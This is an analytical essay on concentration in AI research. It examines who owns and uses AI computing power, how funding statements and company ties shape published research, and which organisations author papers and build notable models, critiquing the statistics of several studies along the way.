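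Epoch AI used capital spending to check analysts' estimate that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre sales. If that share had stayed constant in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in a year when Meta was building rapidly for AI. Epoch AI thought this implausible and raised Meta's share to about 13%. It attributes all the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves to the company that designed them.

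By this method, the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. That is well above their share of Nvidia's sales, which was a little over half, presumably mainly because Google and Amazon also make chips for themselves.

The combined figure is probably more reliable than the figure for any one company. Nvidia's statements limit the possible total for its large customers, but the split between them is based on estimates from a few analysts and Epoch AI's judgement. Epoch AI raised Amazon's share by one percentage point and lowered Google's by one because of a single estimate from Bloomberg. The dataset also omits some owners, so the five companies' true share may be slightly below 71%.

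The five companies' combined 71% share makes ownership of computing power sound more concentrated than it is. Google owns about a quarter of the world's total and Meta about a tenth, which leaves about 36% for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. If none of those three owns more than Google, and nobody outside the five owns more than 5%, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) must be between about 0.12 and 0.16, equivalent to between six and nine equal owners.

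The upward trend may also be weakening. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, customers other than the hyperscalers drove Nvidia's growth, and Epoch AI lowered its figure for the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's sales that quarter to 53%.

### Who uses them

The amount of hardware a company owns is a poor guide to whether it can run large experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from cloud companies. Google owns more computing power than anyone else, but it rents much of it out and uses another share to run search, advertising and YouTube.

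Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five frontier developers were using in December 2025, regardless of who owned the chips. The developer SpaceXAI, formerly called xAI, now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX.

| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
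| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The quality of the evidence varies a good deal. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and Epoch AI converts this into chips. The estimate for DeepMind starts from Google's statement that about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business. But that business also runs Google's own models for companies, and the other half includes the systems that recommend videos and choose advertisements. The range for DeepMind is therefore so wide that it is impossible to tell whether DeepMind or OpenAI had more computing power.

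The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Calculating a share requires a world total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025. Some of those had not yet been installed. About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

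| | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11% | 15% |
| All five developers | 38% | 51% |

This matches the article's conclusion that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operating supply of computing power and the five together probably used less than half. The rest goes to smaller developers, to people running models that anyone can download, and to systems for video, biology, robotics and recommendations, but Epoch AI does not break it down. Computing power is spread fairly evenly among the five. If they were the whole field, the HHI would be 0.22, or 4.5 effective users.

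The share of computing power a company uses can also change much faster than the share it owns. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, which contains about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If nothing else had changed since December, the deal would have halved the computing power SpaceXAI could use and raised Anthropic's by a quarter, although SpaceX still owned the chips.

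OpenAI and Anthropic have recently expanded faster than the world as a whole. Epoch AI offers a deliberately naive projection in which the two start with 20% of the total and quadruple their computing power each year, while the world's supply triples. After *t* years their share is

$$0.20 \times \left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^t$$

which is about 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. Epoch AI considers the evidence too thin for a stable trendline, and the formula must fail eventually, since it passes 100% in the sixth year. What the projection does show is that a moderate difference in growth rates would be enough to make the use of computing power far more concentrated by about 2030.

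### Research and serving customers

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. If so, OpenAI's research and training used perhaps 5 to 8% of the world's operating supply, about half of the company's total share.

Anthropic seems to give research a higher share. According to figures from Tom's Hardware, training, research and internal use took at least half of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2025, and at least two-thirds a year later. Applying those proportions to the chips it was using in December 2025 gives between 0.6 and 0.8 million H100-equivalents, compared with just under 0.9 million for OpenAI. This calculation is crude because it applies shares of spending to numbers of chips and ignores the uncertainty in both totals. Still, Anthropic was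 probably closer to OpenAI in computing power for research than in total computing power.

Companies also use research computing power for much more than training the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that most of the computing power OpenAI used for R&D in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. An outsider who judged the company's research only by its released models would therefore miss most of that work.

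Anthropic describes its computing power as a single resource that all kinds of work share, and does not disclose how it decides the split. It also says that customers want more than it can supply, so any chip assigned to an experiment could be earning money instead. For someone hoping to influence AI research, the people in the company who decide how chips are used may matter more than the owners of the data centre.

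### What the owners control

Companies that own chips have some power over the laboratories that rent them, because a laboratory could lose access. More than half of OpenAI's R&D expense in 2025, $10.59 billion, went to Microsoft, and Zitron believes this most likely paid for training OpenAI's models. Under Emerson's account of dependence, Microsoft's power over OpenAI shrinks as OpenAI finds other suppliers, and OpenAI has since signed deals with Google and Amazon.

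Anthropic's contracts show how hard it can be to judge such dependence from a list of suppliers. Tom's Hardware counts deals worth roughly $800 billion with eight named suppliers, but about half of that sum is for tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed. Anthropic gets them from Google, the chip company Broadcom and other providers. The proportion is approximate because the total mixes minimum payments, upper limits and estimates, but it suggests that Anthropic would find Google much harder to replace than the number of suppliers implies.

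Anthropic cannot leave its main contracts with Google and Amazon unless the supplier seriously breaks them. Its arrangement with SpaceXAI is looser, since either side can cancel with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. SpaceXAI develops competing models, so it will then have a motive and a contractual right to take its chips back, though it would give up about $3 billion a month by doing so.

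None of this gives a supplier a say in which experiments Anthropic runs, and neither does investing in the company. Anthropic's filing describes a class of shares without ordinary voting rights, held mainly by "strategic business partners". Once the offering is complete, a company owned by the seven founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a separate trust will generally be able to choose a majority of the board. A list of Anthropic's largest funders would therefore leave out the people with the most formal control over the company.

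### Computing power for universities

University researchers barely appear in these estimates. Epoch AI groups every owner it does not track separately under "Other" and has no full breakdown of that category, so the universities' share of the world's computing power is unknown.

The gap was already large before the recent expansion. In 2021, company models for image recognition had on average 29 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as university models. The number of parameters is a rough proxy for computing power, and some academics may have chosen to build small models. Canada's records are stronger evidence that academics lacked computing power. Academic demand for graphics processing units (the most common chips in AI work) on the country's national research computing platform grew 25-fold in the decade after 2013, and towards the end of that period the platform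 could meet only about 20% of it.

Several governments have tried to give academics more computing power. China approved a national computing network that academics can use. In the United States, a federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), with a public research cloud and public datasets, and the country has since run a pilot that gives academics computing power. Such a programme would have to be enormous to change the shares above, since 1% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025 was between 120,000 and 160,000 H100-equivalents. But it could matter a great deal to researchers who have no other way to run a large experiment. Those researchers would depend, in Emerson's sense, on the officials who decide which projects get time on the machines.

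## Funding statements in published papers

Funding statements link a funder to a particular piece of research, whereas company accounts and chip estimates give only totals. Databases collect these statements from millions of papers, so anyone with access can count how often each funder appears. This method works well for grants but misses most of what companies spend on their own laboratories.

### From an acknowledgement to a funder

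*AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021) used funding statements to compare six large public agencies. The paper's own statement shows how extracting funders from this text works and where it can go wrong. All the money for the study came from the Open Philanthropy Project, an American foundation. Georgetown University, where three of the five researchers worked, used some of it to pay SciTech Strategies, the company where the other two worked.

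To record this, a database has to find the funding statement, usually near the end of the paper. Software then picks out organisations' names and matches each one to a standard entry, so that different spellings count together. Anyone comparing public and private money must also classify each funder as an agency, a foundation or a company. In this case the correct result is one funder, the foundation. A program that processed the statement literally might also list Georgetown, because Georgetown paid SciTech, and would then count some of the money twice.

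Funding statements rarely give amounts, so a funder can get as much credit for a travel grant as for five years of salaries. Rahkovsky and colleagues assembled 104.9 million papers from all the sciences, and 86.9 million (83%) listed no funder. Some of those papers had no outside money, while others had funding that the authors forgot to mention or a statement that the database lost, and the records don't show which.

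### China's share of 600 research clusters

Rahkovsky and colleagues merged four databases, including a large Chinese-language collection, and used 1.4 billion citation links to sort the papers into about 127,000 clusters of related work. They then used a trained classifier to identify AI papers in English and a search for AI terms to identify those in Chinese. They counted a cluster as AI if it was still active and more than half of its papers were AI papers, which left 600 clusters with 1,032,850 papers.

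This rule includes papers that aren't about AI if most of their cluster is, and excludes AI papers in other clusters. One of the fast-growing "general AI" clusters covered methods for ranking options by several criteria. Authors in China wrote 56% of its papers and authors in the United States wrote 3%. A narrower definition of AI might exclude that cluster, which would lower China's share.

The researchers chose the six funders in advance and searched for each by name and by identification number.

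| Funder | Papers naming it | Share of the six funders' total | Share of all papers in the clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Natural Science Foundation of China (NNSFC) | 256,526 | 75.4% | 24.8% |
| US National Science Foundation (NSF) | 22,984 | 6.8% | 2.2% |
| US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 18,821 | 5.5% | 1.8% |
| European Commission | 18,731 | 5.5% | 1.8% |
| Japan Society for the Promotion of Science | 16,139 | 4.7% | 1.6% |
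| European Research Council | 7,037 | 2.1% | 0.7% |

The NNSFC accounts for 75% of the six funders' combined count of 340,238. Rahkovsky and colleagues write that it "funds 75% of all the funded articles" in these clusters, but the combined count leaves out every other funder. The six counts also give an HHI of 0.58, or 1.7 effective funders, which measures concentration among those six and not across the field.

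The NNSFC's true share of funded AI papers must be at least 25%, because that would be its share if every paper in the clusters had a funder. Data on all sciences allow a rough estimate. Across all sciences, 18 million papers named a funder, and the six agencies were mentioned 9.2 million times in total. If the ratio were the same in AI, about 666,000 AI papers would have named a funder, and the NNSFC would have appeared on a little under 40% of them. The ratio in AI may well be different, so I wouldn't rely on the 40%, but it is a more sensible starting point than 75%.

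The researchers warn that missing statements make "head-to-head comparisons between funding organizations impossible", though they call the NNSFC the largest funder of AI research in their abstract. Its lead over the NSF looks safe. The clusters contain 183,355 papers with an identified American author, and the NNSFC would still lead if the NSF had supported all of them. The size of the lead, about eleven to one, is much less certain. Because several countries have a National Science Foundation, the name search accepted only versions that included "US" or "U.S.", so it could miss papers whose American authors wrote the plain name. The identification numbers would have recovered some of those papers.

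Counting papers also favours agencies that give many small grants. The OECD's ranking by money, described earlier, had the NIH, the NSF and the EU's framework programme at the top. The two rankings may also differ in which countries' agencies supplied data.

National shares are a better measure of how much researchers depend on a funder, since a researcher in Beijing cannot simply apply to the NSF. The NNSFC appears on about 70% of AI papers by authors in China, and Japan's agency on 37% of those by authors in Japan. The NSF appears on only 12% of American papers and the European Commission on 9% of European ones. These figures suggest that China had one dominant public funder of published AI research around 2020 and the United States did not, although an agency's presence on a paper doesn't show how much it influenced the topic.

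To work around missing funding statements, Rahkovsky and colleagues compared the share of papers naming a funder in each cluster with that funder's median share across clusters. Every agency except the NNSFC exceeded its median in the cluster on bias and fairness. Authors in China wrote 1% of the papers in that cluster, but 37% of the papers across the AI clusters that the researchers expected to grow fastest.

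So the NNSFC, the agency with the most papers, was the least visible in fairness research, a subject close to what Muehlhauser and Sinick wanted more of. It may have received few proposals on fairness, and Chinese work on the subject may have ended up in other clusters. Its low visibility therefore isn't necessarily a large opportunity for someone hoping to redirect the field.

### Company money at ten conferences

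A group at the University of Göttingen published a count of company funding in December 2025. It covers 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences and uses funding information from Scopus, a commercial database of research papers. One researcher classified 5% of the funders' names by hand, which covered 74% of all mentions, and a program searched for names at least 90% similar to those of known companies. The ten conferences leave out NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, which the group replaced with another machine learning conference.

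Companies funded less than 2% of the papers in 2015 and more than 11% in 2020, after which their share declined. The group puts the companies' share at 9% for 2018 to 2022 as a whole. The table divides the papers into three categories. The h-index in the fifth column is the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each.

| | Papers | Share of papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h-index | h-index divided by papers |
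|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-funded | 4,801 | 9.6% | 86 | 304 | 570 | 11.9% |
| Otherwise funded | 25,190 | 50.6% | 44 | 171 | 893 | 3.5% |
| No funder recorded | 19,820 | 39.8% | 10 | 49 | 380 | 1.9% |

Multiplying mean citations per paper by the number of papers gives industry-funded work about 22% of all citations, more than twice its share of papers. The exact figure is doubtful, because the means imply a total of 6.7 million citations, but the group describes a dataset with about 2.3 million citations to AI papers. The period is also unclear, because the group dates the 49,811 papers to 1998–2022 in one place and to the last five years in another.

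The researchers conclude that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of otherwise funded papers and 2% of the rest. These percentages, shown in the last column of the table, favour small groups of papers. The h-index also sets a different threshold for each group. An industry-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as high-impact, while an otherwise funded one needed 893.

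A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that in a group of *N* papers, the number with at least *x* citations is *kN*/*x*, where a higher *k* means a better-cited group. The h-index is the point at which the number of papers equals the number of citations, so *kN*/*h* = *h*, and

$$h = \sqrt{kN}, \qquad \frac{h}{N} = \sqrt{\frac{k}{N}}$$

If a group becomes four times as large and its papers are just as well cited as before, its h-index doubles and the ratio halves. The otherwise funded group is 5.2 times as large as the industry-funded one, so size alone would make the industry ratio 2.3 times as high. The observed ratio is 3.3 times as high. Solving for *k* gives about 68 for industry-funded papers and 32 for otherwise funded ones, a factor of 2.1, close to the factor of 2.0 between the medians. Industry-funded papers therefore attract about twice as many citations as otherwise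 funded ones, a smaller difference than the observed ratio suggests.

The group also reports a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and says that funding type therefore accounts for 13.3% of the variance. The proportion of variance is the square of the correlation:

$$0.133^2 \approx 0.018$$

That is less than 2%. The tiny p-value adds little, since with almost 50,000 papers a correlation of 0.02 would pass the same threshold. The researchers say the result comes from Levene's test, which compares the spread of values within different groups and does not produce a correlation.

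By the group's own measure, industry-funded papers favoured their own kind less strongly than the other two funding types did, which weakens another of its headline claims, that industry-funded research is unusually insular. The group calculated the share of each funding type's citations that went to industry-funded papers, then subtracted the average for the three types from the industry figure. The difference was 2 percentage points. A relative measure might support the claim, because 2 points is a bigger excess for a small group than for a large one. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of references to industry-funded work also rose no faster in industry-funded papers (41%) than in otherwise funded ones (44%).

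The claim that industry-funded papers cite more recent work is correct, but the difference is small, at about seven weeks. The average reference was 4.79 years old in industry-funded papers and 4.92 years old in papers with other funding.

None of these comparisons shows that company money makes a paper more influential. Companies may choose researchers whose work already attracts attention, and some highly cited papers introduce software that others cite whenever they use it. *Visibility Is Not Disruption*, a guest post on a University of Hong Kong blog, distinguishes being cited from changing a field's direction. It classifies papers by where their authors work, not by who funded them. After statistical adjustment, company papers had a 19.3% chance of reaching the most-cited tenth of their year, compared with 9.4% for academic papers. But company papers had only a 7.8% chance of reaching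 the top tenth on a "disruption" index, compared with 10.3% for academic papers. The index is high when later papers cite a work but don't cite the earlier papers it built on.

### Why the two studies have different leaders

In the Göttingen data, the most frequent funder is the EU's Horizon 2020 programme, with 3% of all funding mentions. Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and the German Research Foundation follow with 1.8% each, so the top three together account for under 7%. Rahkovsky and colleagues put a single agency, the National Natural Science Foundation of China, at 75%, and found that almost 14 times as many papers named it as named the European Commission.

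The two studies disagree partly because they searched for different funders. The British and German agencies could not have ranked first in the earlier study because they were not among the six funders it looked for. The studies also drew on different papers: Rahkovsky and colleagues included Chinese-language journals, which presumably raised the NNSFC's count, while the Göttingen group used papers from ten international conferences.

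The NNSFC's absence from the top three is hard to believe. Two of the ten conferences specialise in computer vision, where Rahkovsky and colleagues found that Chinese authors were dominant and the NNSFC was disproportionately active. Authors write "NSFC", "NNSFC" and several versions of the full name, and a likely explanation is that each version was counted as a separate funder, too small to lead the list. The Göttingen group merged variants of company names, such as Google and Google Cloud. If it did not do the same for public agencies, its ranking of them means little. Its estimate of industry's share would be less affected, since that depends on identifying which funders are companies, not on ranking them.

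### Ties that a paper does not mention

A funding statement covers one piece of work, but a researcher may have had ties to a company for decades. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) looked for these longer ties among 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They searched the professors' websites and CVs for links to 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

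Seventy-seven of the professors had received a grant or award from one of these companies at some point in their careers, 72 apparently had not, and 118 gave too little information to tell. The study's main figure of 52% excludes the unknown cases. The share would be 29% if none of them had received such funding and 73% if all of them had. A broader measure, which also counts past employment and company support during graduate study, gives 84% of the professors with known histories, and between 47% and 91% of the whole group.

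Abdalla and Abdalla were most concerned about professors who had published on the ethics of AI. Of the 33 whose funding they could establish, 19 (58%) had received company money. They took this to show that most AI ethics faculty were seeking funding from large technology companies. But a single award from fifteen years earlier was enough to count, so the figure doesn't show that anyone was seeking company money in 2020. The share among all AI professors was also 58% (48 of 83), so by this measure those who worked on ethics were no more or less likely to have received company money than AI professors overall.

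The counts for individual companies are more useful for judging concentration. One company had funded 44 of the 77 professors, a second had funded 25, and the other four had funded between 9 and 14 each. These counts add up to 118, so many professors had more than one sponsor. On Emerson's account, that would make them less dependent on any one company. The study didn't record how much the companies gave, and its four universities are among the richest in the field. Abdalla and Abdalla say that the results don't generalise to all academics.

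They also compared the technology companies with the tobacco industry, while conceding that the analogy is imperfect and that they could not prove any intent to influence academics. By 1986 the tobacco companies' research council claimed to have spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking, and the people in charge rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. Readers of the acknowledgements in those papers could have identified the funder, but not the proposals it had rejected.

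Other kinds of company funding never appear in acknowledgements. Amazon and the NSF jointly paid for a $20 million programme on fairness in AI, and a paper from it that thanked only the NSF would leave out Amazon's part. Companies also pay for conferences. Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* (2022) examined sponsorship of 25 leading computer science conferences between 2019 and 2021. The ten sponsors that supported the most conferences included Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Google's subsidiary DeepMind. They often gave tens of thousands of dollars per conference, which is very little compared with a research budget, but every researcher who attended benefited and none would have listed the sponsorship as funding.

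Company involvement appears to have kept growing after the Grey Hoodie study. *The Elephant in the Room* (Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues, 2023) examined 78,187 papers on language processing and the CVs of 701 researchers. It found that industry's presence among authors rose by 180% between 2017 and 2022, and that a few companies accounted for most of the industry publications. Those companies also supported academics through grants and internships, but an internship is unlikely to appear in the funding statement of a paper written two years later.

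AI papers do not consistently disclose their authors' ties to companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined an article by 17 authors that called for AI policy to rest on scientific evidence. Five of the 17, including a vice-president of AI research at Meta and founders of several AI companies, had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) finds that most scientists know they should report direct payments and shares, but disagree about whether to declare past funding, special access to data or collaboration with a company. It suggests that journals may need to audit papers they have already published.

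### Research that companies do themselves

Company employees seldom name a funder in their papers, because their employer pays their salaries and supplies the computers. The database then records no funder. In the Göttingen study, such a paper falls into the same group as one that a student wrote without a grant.

Papers without a recorded funder make up 40% of the total, so the possible error is large. If a tenth of them were in-house company research, industry would have funded 13.6% of the 49,811 papers instead of 9.6%. If half were, the figure would be 29.5%, and if all were, it would reach its upper limit of 49%. Counting these papers as industry-funded would also change the citation figures.

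The apparent fall in industry funding after 2020 has the same weakness. The Göttingen group suggests that companies may have cut costs, but also that they were turning away from conferences. Meta and OpenAI released their reports on the LLaMA and GPT-4 models outside conferences. The count would fall whether companies stopped funding academics or published their results elsewhere.

Much of the largest spending produces no papers. None of OpenAI's research budget had to appear in a funding statement. The NNSFC appears on a quarter of a million papers because the researchers it supports publish their work and name it as a funder. When companies do publish papers, the authors' affiliations are a better guide to who paid than the acknowledgements.

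## Who writes the papers and builds the models

Papers usually list their authors' institutions, and there is rarely doubt about who developed a well-known model. Companies write about one in nine AI papers but build more than nine in ten of the best-known models.

### The notable models of 2025

Industry accounted for 91.6% of the 95 notable models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of this year's AI Index. Of the other eight models, five were collaborations between companies and universities, and one was purely academic. The count by organisation covers 2025 and the period since 2014. A dash means the organisation was not among the twenty listed.

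| Organisation | Notable models, 2025 | Notable models, 2014–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 59 |
| Google | 12 | 191 |
| Alibaba | 11 | 25 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 13 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 5 | – |
| DeepSeek | 4 | – |
| Tsinghua University | 4 | 26 |
| Meta | 3 | 86 |
| Nvidia | 2 | 29 |
| Microsoft | – | 42 |
| Stanford University | – | 26 |

OpenAI, Google and Alibaba built 42 of the 95 models, or 44%. The HHI for all the listed organisations is between 0.09 and 0.10, which is equivalent to ten or eleven developers of equal size. Several versions released by one company in a year each count separately, so these shares don't measure how much research each company did.

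Concentration is higher within each country. The United States had 50 notable models and China had 30. If all the models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI count as American, those four companies built 86% of the American total. Alibaba built more than a third of the Chinese total.

The leading developers also change. Google has built about a quarter of notable models since 2014, but only 13% of those from 2025. Meta ranks second for the whole period and had three models in 2025, while Microsoft ranks fourth and doesn't appear in the 2025 list. Someone who had spent the previous decade building relationships at Meta and Microsoft would have had little access to the developers of 2025's notable models.

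### How a model gets onto the list

Epoch AI's hand-picked list of models favours companies that can afford to set performance records. A model can also qualify by attracting many citations, but a small model that a university group trains to test a theory of learning rarely gets enough of them.

The list of 95 models is also tiny compared with the number people train. In 2025, users uploaded more than a million models to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Many are slight modifications of existing ones, so they shouldn't all count equally, but the list shows only who builds the most prominent models.

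Epoch AI's rule for classifying joint work raises industry's share a little further. According to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, a model counts as a collaboration only if at least 30% of its authors come from companies and at least 30% from universities, so a model with 80 company authors and 20 university authors would count as industry's. In the 2025 list, universities and their institutes are credited nine times, but only six models count as academic or collaborative. If those nine credits were for nine different models, reclassifying the extra three would lower industry's share to about 88%. The choice of which models to include affects industry's share much more than this rule does.

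Epoch AI also adds models to its database after the fact. The published chapter uses a copy from 12 February 2026, which lists 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones. On its website, Stanford HAI gives 59 and 35 for the same year, and still puts industry's share at over 90%. Later additions could change an organisation's exact count but are unlikely to change industry's dominance of the list.

Ranking developers by downloads gives a different result. Google and Meta used to be the main developers of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, according to Stanford HAI, but they now account for a relatively small share, while communities of independent developers have grown. These data cover only the 200 most downloaded models each week and leave out models available only through the developer's own service, including many of the most capable ones.

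### Authors of papers

Academic institutions produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, government institutions 12.4%, companies 11.5% and non-profit organisations 4.6%. Stanford HAI calculated these shares from a database with about 258,000 publications for that year, leaving out those with unknown affiliations. Companies had a larger share in the United States (about 25%) and China (18%). If papers with known affiliations are typical, companies' share in the rest of the world must average about 6%.

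China had the largest share of all publications at 17.8%, followed by Europe at 11.1%, India at 7.6% and the United States at 7.3%. Citations appear to be more concentrated, since China, Europe and the United States together had 36% of publications and 53% of citations. Some of this gap may exist because many papers have no recorded country. If those papers attract few citations, leaving them unassigned lowers the three regions' share of publications more than their share of citations.

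Stanford HAI also lists the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year. Stanford University and Google led the 2024 list with seven each, followed by the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Microsoft with five each. Together, these four institutions contributed to at most 24 of the 100. Authors in the United States contributed to 46, down from 64 in 2021, and authors in China contributed to 41, up from 33.

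The number of industry papers on this list fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. But Google contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, so the count of six must exclude at least some papers that companies wrote with others. Companies therefore wrote fewer of the most-cited papers on their own, perhaps because they published less, collaborated more or attracted fewer citations. The 2024 list will change as those papers collect more citations.

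### Leading conferences after 2012

Companies have a much larger presence at the leading conferences than in the literature as a whole. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019 to see what changed after 2012. That year, a neural network trained on graphics processors won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a margin that surprised the field. Deep learning, the method behind it, soon became dominant.

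Ten of the conferences were about AI and 47 were about other parts of computer science. For each AI conference, Ahmed and Wahed used a weighted combination of the 47 non-AI conferences to estimate how many papers each kind of institution would have published there without the 2012 result. They subtracted this estimate from the actual number. They used full counting in their main analysis and repeated it with fractional counting.

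| Group | Change in papers per AI conference per year, full counting | Fractional counting |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | +46.6 | +26.0 |
| 46 large technology companies | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | no clear change | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | no clear change | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

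Full counting makes the rise of companies and elite universities look about twice as large because many new papers were collaborations. Papers by companies alone rose by about eight per conference per year, while papers by companies and universities together rose by 41. The top 50 universities took part in most of these collaborations. Fractional counting shows a loss for every group of universities outside the top 50. The five university estimates add up to a net loss of about 13 papers per conference per year, compared with a gain of 26 for companies.

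Large companies were responsible for much of the change. When Ahmed and Wahed excluded the ten largest technology companies, the increase fell from 46.6 for all companies to 19.9 for the rest. Microsoft alone had 3,302 papers at the AI conferences over the 20 years, more than the 3,173 from all the historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges in the United States combined.

Two checks support the result. Ahmed and Wahed found no similar change at software engineering conferences, and none at AI conferences when they pretended that the breakthrough had happened in 2009. One weakness is that they chose the large technology companies from a 2018 list, which includes firms that grew during the period, partly because of AI. Comparing AI conferences with others partly corrects for this, since a growing company would probably publish more at those too. The design also gives stronger evidence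 that AI conferences diverged from the rest than it does about the cause. Ahmed and Wahed attribute the divergence partly to unequal access to computing power, based on the terms that different groups used in their papers, but companies were also hiring many AI researchers then.

They later measured that hiring with Neil Thompson in a 2023 *Science* paper, which they summarise in Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*. Nearly 70% of people with new AI doctorates went to companies in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. In the life sciences, the share stayed between roughly 30% and 40%. Academics may still write most of the papers in a field where most new doctorates go to companies, because company researchers also work on products and unpublished models.

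The same researchers found an earlier gap between industry's share of papers and its share of models. Company authors contributed to 38% of papers at ten leading conferences in 2020, up from 22% in 2000. Industry's share of the largest models rose much more, from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Across 20 benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), companies had the leading model 26% of the time in 2013 and 90% in 2022. The benchmark figures include models that companies built with universities, so they overstate what companies achieved alone.

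In language research, Abdalla and colleagues found a company author on 14% of papers in 2022, up from 5% in 2017. Here too, companies favoured the leading conferences. At EMNLP, one of these conferences, the share rose from 3% to about a quarter within a decade. The search covered only the 100 largest technology companies on the New York Stock Exchange, so it could miss private companies such as OpenAI.

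Their figures for single companies are less reliable. They report that Microsoft appeared on 12% of all papers in the collection, IBM on 8% and Google's parent company on 7%. Microsoft's figure can't be right if all companies together appeared on only 5% of papers in 2017 and 14% in 2022. The percentages probably refer to a smaller set, such as the papers where the search found an affiliation.

Affiliations also miss some ties between companies and academics. Abdalla and colleagues looked up the careers of 681 authors from a 2022 conference, and 74% of the students with enough information online had held a company scholarship or internship. Most of their papers would still count as academic.

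### Which companies' research others use

*Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) compares companies by their papers, citations, training runs and new methods. It covers 66,175 papers from January 2010 to June 2023 and counts each paper's citations in its year of publication and the next three years. Multiplying a company's number of papers by its mean citations per paper gives a rough citation total.

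| Company | Papers | Mean citations | Approximate total citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 14,550 | 23 | 335,000 |
| Google (without DeepMind) | 10,094 | 43 | 434,000 |
| Meta | 3,329 | 56 | 186,000 |
| Baidu | 1,920 | 19 | 36,000 |
| DeepMind | 755 | 91 | 69,000 |
| OpenAI | 163 | 125 | 20,000 |

Microsoft and Google wrote about 37% of the papers in the collection. OpenAI's papers received the most citations per paper on average, but in total they received less than a twentieth as many as Google's. A ranking by total citations would have placed OpenAI far down the list a few months after it trained GPT-4, in what Cottier and colleagues believed was the largest training run up to then.

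A few errors can change OpenAI's figures a lot because they rest on so few papers. The database originally failed to connect OpenAI with the paper on GPT-3, one of its best-known models. It also credited OpenAI with a reprint of the paper on the 2012 ImageNet winner, because one of the authors had since moved there. Cottier and colleagues removed the reprint and added 82 missing papers, which raised OpenAI's total from about 13,000 citations to 20,000 but lowered its citations per author per year from 163 to 96. Another database, Semantic Scholar, recorded on average 4.2 times as many citations for OpenAI's papers as the first database did, and 1.9 times as many for the companies overall.

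To measure influence more directly, the researchers identified methods that large language models use, traced each to the organisation that first published it, and checked which appeared in the ten largest publicly documented models. Google's methods were the most widely adopted, about three times as often as OpenAI's. They included the Transformer, the design on which large language models are based. This is good evidence that competitors build on Google's research. But anyone could use the Transformer once Google had published it, so its wide adoption gave Google little control over what competitors did next.

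Chinese companies published many papers but had fewer citations per author than the leading American companies. Huawei ranked fourth by number of papers and Tencent sixth. SenseTime, known for computer vision, was an exception, with 37 citations per author compared with Microsoft's 26. Tencent rose from fewer than 10 citations per author in 2010–2016 to more than 30 in 2017–2023. These results leave out the large amount of Chinese research published in places the database doesn't cover well.

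*Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) ranks institutions by how many papers they published on large language models from 2019 to 2024. Companies led in the early years, but by 2024 the leaders were Tsinghua and Zhejiang universities in China, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The ranking doesn't show how far ahead they were, and a company could fall in it without publishing less if universities published more.

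The paper suggests that universities gained partly through collaboration with companies and access to openly available models. If so, many of the new academic papers depend on systems that companies built. The company decides whether to release a model in a form that outsiders can examine, though a university group can then choose what to study about it.

### Datasets that everyone uses

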